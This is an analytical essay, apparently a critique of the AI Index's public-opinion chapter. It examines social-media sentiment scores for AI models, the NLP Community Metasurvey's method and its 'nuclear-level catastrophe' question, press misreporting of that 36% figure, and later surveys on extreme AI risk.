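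GLM-130B, a Chinese language model, is a clearer contradiction. The editors describe "very negative sentiment" about its ties to the Chinese government, but it scored +55. The timing of the criticism may explain the mismatch. The editors quote a Twitter post about a license that forbids using the model to undermine China's national security. The number in the post's web address encodes when it was posted, which was 2 February 2023. If most of the criticism came after the New Year, the 2022 score would not include it.

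A second quoted post also seems to be from 2023. It announces that ChatGPT had passed an MBA exam from the Wharton business school, a result that Wharton professor Christian Terwiesch published in January 2023. The editors also write that sentiment about ChatGPT was "growing ever more mixed", but the chart has only one score for ChatGPT, so it can't show a change.

According to a footnote, the models' shares of conversation are shares of all social media conversation about AI. They add up to about 13% in the first quarter, 54% in the second, 90% in the third and 99% in the fourth. That would mean almost every post about AI by the end of 2022 named one of these 15 models, which is hard to believe. More likely, the total for the last quarter included little besides posts about the models. ChatGPT's 52% would then be its share of conversation about the 15 models, which is still remarkable for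 a chatbot available for only 32 days of the quarter.

Make-A-Video's 33% share of the third quarter is odder, because Meta announced the model on 29 September 2022, with two days left in the quarter, yet its share is larger than that of Stable Diffusion, which had been public since August. *Measuring nationwide US online media mentions of fish*, a study that used the same platform under its newer name, Quid, describes how users build searches from terms to include and exclude. Stray matches could have inflated the figures for both Make-A-Video and Gato, a DeepMind model with 18% of the third quarter, since "make a video" is an everyday phrase and "gato" is Spanish for cat. The editors don't publish the search terms, except to note that they searched for "DALL-E" and not "DALL-E 2".

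### Posts as evidence of opinion

Social media posts are better evidence of what people are talking about than of how many approve of it. Almost any count of posts would show the surge around LaMDA, regardless of how tone is scored. Posts can also reveal subjects that pollsters haven't thought of. Artists complained in 2022 that Stable Diffusion had learned from stolen work, and none of the chapter's polls included a question about that. *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter* (2023) makes a similar case for social media analysis, which can break sentiment down by detailed topic.

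Sentiment totals are much weaker evidence, because they depend on who posts and where. *Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era* (2023) analyzed 33,912 comments from 388 Reddit communities and found that sentiment varied by community and topic. Emory University's *Using social media to assess public sentiment* reports that the marketing researchers David Schweidel and Wendy Moe concluded that measures of public sentiment fall short when they ignore differences between sites. The AI Index combines all sites into one score per model per quarter.

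Moe, Netzer and Schweidel note that many studies have found online word of mouth about products to be mostly positive. This fits the chart, where 32 of the 36 scores are above zero. A score of +32 may therefore be unremarkable, or even low. For AlphaCode, the editors attribute the high scores partly to positive press coverage, and one of their two sample posts came from *Science* magazine.

One way to test such scores is to compare them with polls on the same subject. Greenbook, a market-research publication, describes an early attempt by Mitch Lovett and Paulo Albuquerque, who correlated NetBase's net sentiment with polls for more than 30 races for governor and US senator in 2010. Their results were tentative at the time. Elections suit this kind of test because the posts and polls concern the same candidates. The AI Index doesn't include a comparable test for AI.

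Pew's December 2022 survey of Americans allows a rough comparison with social media posts, since it fell within ChatGPT's first month. NetBase's formula, applied to the 15% who were more excited than concerned about AI and the 38% who were more concerned than excited, gives a score of −43. Posts about ChatGPT in the same weeks scored +32. The survey asked about AI in general, and someone could worry about that while enjoying a new chatbot. Even so, a reader who treated the posts as a measure of public opinion would have expected Americans to be pleased with AI, a few months before the share who were more concerned jumped to 52%.

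## The survey of language researchers and its catastrophe question

In Pew's 2021 survey, about 3% of American adults named AI becoming too powerful as their main reason for concern. In the survey of natural language processing (NLP) researchers, 36% agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war. Much of the difference probably comes from the questions, because Pew asked people to name a danger themselves, while the researchers only had to agree with a statement about one.

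That statement was one of 32 in the NLP Community Metasurvey, whose results Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) reported in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* They wanted to know what researchers thought about the field's controversies and whether researchers knew what their colleagues thought. Someone who misjudges colleagues' views may waste effort defending a position that nearly everyone already holds.

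### Who answered

The survey had 480 respondents, but the results cover only the 327 who had co-authored at least two papers since 2019 in the main venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). Michael and colleagues counted 6,323 people who met this requirement, so about 5% of them took part. Stanford HAI reports that 480 people responded and that 68% of them had at least two papers, but not that its charts leave out the rest.

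The 327 respondents weren't a random sample, which would have had a margin of error of about five percentage points. The team advertised on Twitter, emailed ACL members, handed out stickers at a conference in Dublin and promised to give $10 to charity for each response. Americans made up 58% of respondents but 35% of the association's members, and people in Asia and the Pacific made up 8% of respondents but 26% of members. Twitter users were probably overrepresented too. About three-quarters of respondents followed the field there, and 37% had heard about the survey that way, though nobody knows how many of the 6,323 use Twitter.

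Michael and colleagues decided not to correct these imbalances by weighting, partly because they had too few respondents from Asia. Weighting would have made about 26 people from Asia and the Pacific represent a quarter of the field. Stanford HAI calls the survey one of the most complete pictures of AI researchers' attitudes toward AI research. That fairly describes its range of topics, but its respondents came from one branch of AI, and 73% worked in academia.

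### A scale without a midpoint

Respondents could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree with each statement. Michael and colleagues left out a neutral answer to make people choose a side, and told them to pick a "weakly" answer even if their view was "depends, leaning negative". Those unable to choose could say that the question was ill-posed, that they knew too little or preferred not to answer.

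The published percentages add "agree" to "weakly agree" and exclude everyone who didn't take a side. Suppose 100 people see a statement, 10 decline to take a side, 12 agree and 20 weakly agree. The reported figure is 32 out of 90, or 36%, although only 12 people agreed without reservation. In the actual survey, 30% expected an "NLP winter" within ten years, meaning that funding and jobs would fall by at least half from their peak, but only 7% chose plain "agree".

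The statements were also one-sided, as in the Ipsos survey, so a tendency to agree could have raised the figures. Michael and colleagues considered showing some people a negated version of each statement, which would have tested for this, but thought it would complicate the analysis. The team acknowledged in its invitation, LINGUIST List's *Call for Participation in the NLP Community Metasurvey*, that it had chosen a "subjective and biased subset of questions".

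### What researchers thought their colleagues believed

The "meta" in the survey's name refers to its second half, which Stanford HAI left out of the chapter. After each group of statements, respondents predicted what percentage of their colleagues would agree, choosing from five bands such as 0–20% or 20–40%. Michael and colleagues averaged these predictions, using the midpoint of each band.

Researchers misjudged their colleagues' views most on scaling, the practice of improving AI models by giving them more data and computing power. Only 17% agreed that existing techniques, scaled up with resources that could exist this century, would be enough to solve any important practical problem in NLP. The average prediction was 47%. Researchers also underestimated how many colleagues wanted more ideas from other sciences, predicting 53% when the actual figure was 82%.

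Some of these gaps may be artificial, because people who don't know what their colleagues think tend to guess near the middle, which makes any lopsided result look like a surprise. But that can't easily explain why respondents, on average, predicted much more support for scaling than for linguistic theory, when scaling actually had much less. They predicted that 38% would think explicit linguistic structure necessary for some important problems, and 50% did.

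Respondents predicted 37% agreement on the catastrophe question, almost exactly the actual 36% that later made headlines.

### The catastrophe statement

The statement called it "plausible" that, before the century ends, the decisions of an AI or machine learning system could lead to a catastrophe no less severe than all-out nuclear war. The comparison is about the scale of the harm, so the catastrophe need not involve nuclear weapons. Respondents didn't give a probability, and they could agree without thinking such a catastrophe was likely.

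"Plausible" is the weakest part of the wording. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2023) warns, in the version published in July 2023, that readers could take the word to mean either merely possible or likely. Someone who put the risk at 1% and someone who put it at 60% could both have agreed, while another person at 1% could have disagreed.

Respondents also imagined different events. According to Michael and colleagues, some thought it ridiculous that AI could start a nuclear war, because nobody would give it the "big red button". Others thought that a system with only a minor role in warning of an attack could make a disastrous mistake at a tense moment. The second scenario doesn't require superhuman intelligence, so the 36% doesn't measure how many respondents feared that AI would escape human control.

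Some respondents commented that "all-out nuclear war" was far too strong and that they would have agreed with a milder statement. Michael and colleagues conclude that 36% underestimates how many researchers were seriously concerned about AI's negative effects. This is reasonable for harm in general, but because "plausible" is vague, the figure could overstate concern about a disaster on the scale of nuclear war. Other respondents objected that AI systems don't make decisions, since people choose the training data, the design and where to use the system. A person with that view could expect a catastrophe involving AI and still reject the statement.

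Agreement was higher among women (46%) and among people who considered themselves members of an under-represented minority in the field (53%). Michael and colleagues suggest that the harm technology has already done to these groups may have made them more pessimistic. The survey had no question about their reasons. Each group had only about 80 people, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

Most respondents who found a catastrophe plausible also expected future NLP research to do more good than harm. This group made up 23% of all respondents. They may have thought the risk small, or the possible benefits large enough to justify it. Still, 60% of those who didn't expect the research to do more good than harm found a catastrophe plausible, compared with 32% of those who did.

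### Short labels and full statements

Michael and colleagues gave each statement a short label for their charts, but respondents saw only the full statements. The paper shows both side by side. Stanford HAI printed only the labels, several of which differ in meaning from the full statements. The table paraphrases the full statements.

| Label in the chapter | What respondents read | Agreed | Predicted |
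|---|---|---|---|
| AI could soon lead to revolutionary societal change | Automation of work could plausibly change society this century at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 73% | 57% |
| AGI is an important concern | Understanding how artificial general intelligence might develop, with its benefits and risks, should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 58% | 56% |
| LMs understand language | Some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense | 51% | 49% |
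| AI decisions could cause nuclear-level catastrophe | It is plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36% | 37% |

In the first label, "soon" refers to a period that still had 78 years left. The third label turns a claim about what some future language model could do into one about language models ("LMs") in general. Stanford HAI read it that way, writing that a small majority believed certain types of AI "can actually understand language". A researcher could have agreed with the full statement while thinking that no model in 2022 understood language at all.

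The label about artificial general intelligence (AGI) makes a research priority sound like a worry. Someone who expected only benefits from AGI could have agreed that researchers should study it. The term usually means AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking, but Michael and colleagues deliberately left it undefined and asked respondents to use their preferred definition.

Stanford HAI made its own mistake in describing an NLP winter as a slowdown or stagnation in research and development. The survey statement mentioned only funding and jobs, which could also collapse if a few rich companies took over the work. Some respondents suggested that NLP might merge with the rest of AI.

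### Industry influence and regulation

Michael and colleagues give inconsistent figures about industry. Their charts show that 77% thought private firms had too much influence and 86% expected industry to produce the most-cited research, but their text gives 74% and 82%. Stanford HAI's editors correctly copied the figures from the charts, while The Decoder, a technology news site, used those in the text.

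On influence, 77% fits the paper's other numbers better than 74%. Michael and colleagues report that 82% of academics and 58% of people in industry agreed. With 240 academics and 72 people in industry, the combined figure is about 76% or 77%. An overall figure of 74% would require nearly all of the 14 people at non-profits and in government to have disagreed. This calculation assumes that similar shares of each group took a side. A sample with more people from industry would have produced a lower overall figure.

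The 41% who wanted regulation are harder to interpret. The statement was that governments should regulate the development and deployment of NLP systems, and Michael and colleagues meant it to cover any regulation. On that reading, 59% of those who took a side wanted no rules. Comments suggest that many people read the statement differently. Some said their answer depended on the use, or on whether general laws about privacy and energy counted. The 41% therefore probably understates support for at least some rules, although Michael and colleagues still see general skepticism about regulation in the result.

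### The 36% in the press

The catastrophe figure made news before the AI Index included it. Lifeboat Foundation's *A third of scientists working on AI* (2022), a post dated 24 September 2022, has a headline reporting that these scientists "say it could cause global disaster". IFLScience, a popular science site, also covered the survey, and the opening of its article does not mention Stanford. The AI Index later republished the finding under a new date and Stanford's more famous name.

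*A.I. could lead to a 'nuclear-level catastrophe'* (Bove, 2023), published in Fortune on 10 April 2023, attributed the view to "a third of researchers" in its headline and referred to "researchers surveyed by Stanford". It also reported that a large majority expected the field's future effect to be positive. Futurism and The Jerusalem Post also credited the survey to Stanford's institute, and Fortune (2023) still called it a Stanford survey on 3 May. The editors aren't to blame for this misattribution, because the chapter names Michael and colleagues under every chart of their results.

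Other changes affected the meaning:

- Gizmodo's *A bunch of AI researchers* described the respondents as AI researchers "all over the world", though most lived in the United States.
- The Jerusalem Post asked how AI could lead to a nuclear catastrophe and turned to AI's uses in nuclear science, mistaking the measure of harm for its cause.
- Atlas VPN, a seller of privacy software, put out a release claiming that over a third of "credible AI experts" believed AI *will* cause such a catastrophe this century. IT-Online and Electronic Specifier's *36% of researchers fear nuclear-level AI catastrophe* both printed the claim.

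Fox News was more careful than its competitors in some respects and less careful in others. *Researchers predict artificial intelligence could lead to a 'nuclear-level catastrophe'* (Koberg, 2023) credited researchers from three universities and noted that more people disagreed with the statement than agreed. But its headline turned a judgment about plausibility into a prediction, and the article misquoted "plausible" as "possible". The Atlas VPN release has the same misquotation, including a typing error ("a least as bad"), which suggests that its writers copied the statement from Fox News or a shared source without checking the paper.

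Common Dreams, drawing on a report by Al Jazeera, gave one of the more accurate accounts. It said that the AI Index included the findings and that the 327 experts had answered months before ChatGPT's release. But its headline figure was the share who "worry" about catastrophe, and agreeing with the statement does not show that a respondent worries about it.

### Later surveys on extreme risks

Newer surveys tend to ask for a probability, which avoids the ambiguity of "plausible". In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the median estimate was a 5% chance of something like human extinction, though one of the four versions of the question had a median of 10%. A researcher with a 5% estimate could have agreed or disagreed with the catastrophe statement, so the two surveys don't conflict. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates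 Apocalyptic Risks* quotes the AI ethics researcher Margaret Mitchell criticizing AI Impacts for leaving out conferences devoted to ethics.

The 36% is close to a figure from a more recent survey about AI and national security, but the similarity means little because the two surveys asked different questions of different groups. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that 40% of respondents saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2050. The institute defined a catastrophe as at least 10 million deaths, a much lower threshold than all-out nuclear war, and its question covered a period about 50 years shorter.

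In Severin Field's survey of AI experts, a much higher share, 78%, agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, according to a secondhand report in Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026). Field asked what researchers should care about, and people can think a danger deserves attention even if they consider it very unlikely. The question is therefore closer to the Metasurvey's statement on making AGI a priority, which 58% agreed with.

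None of these surveys repeats the 2022 statement, so they can't show whether researchers have become more worried. Asking for numbers also has limits. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that people in the industry use "p(doom)" for their estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe, but that there is no scientific method for calculating it. An estimate of 5% shows what a researcher believes more clearly than "plausible" does, but it may be no better founded.
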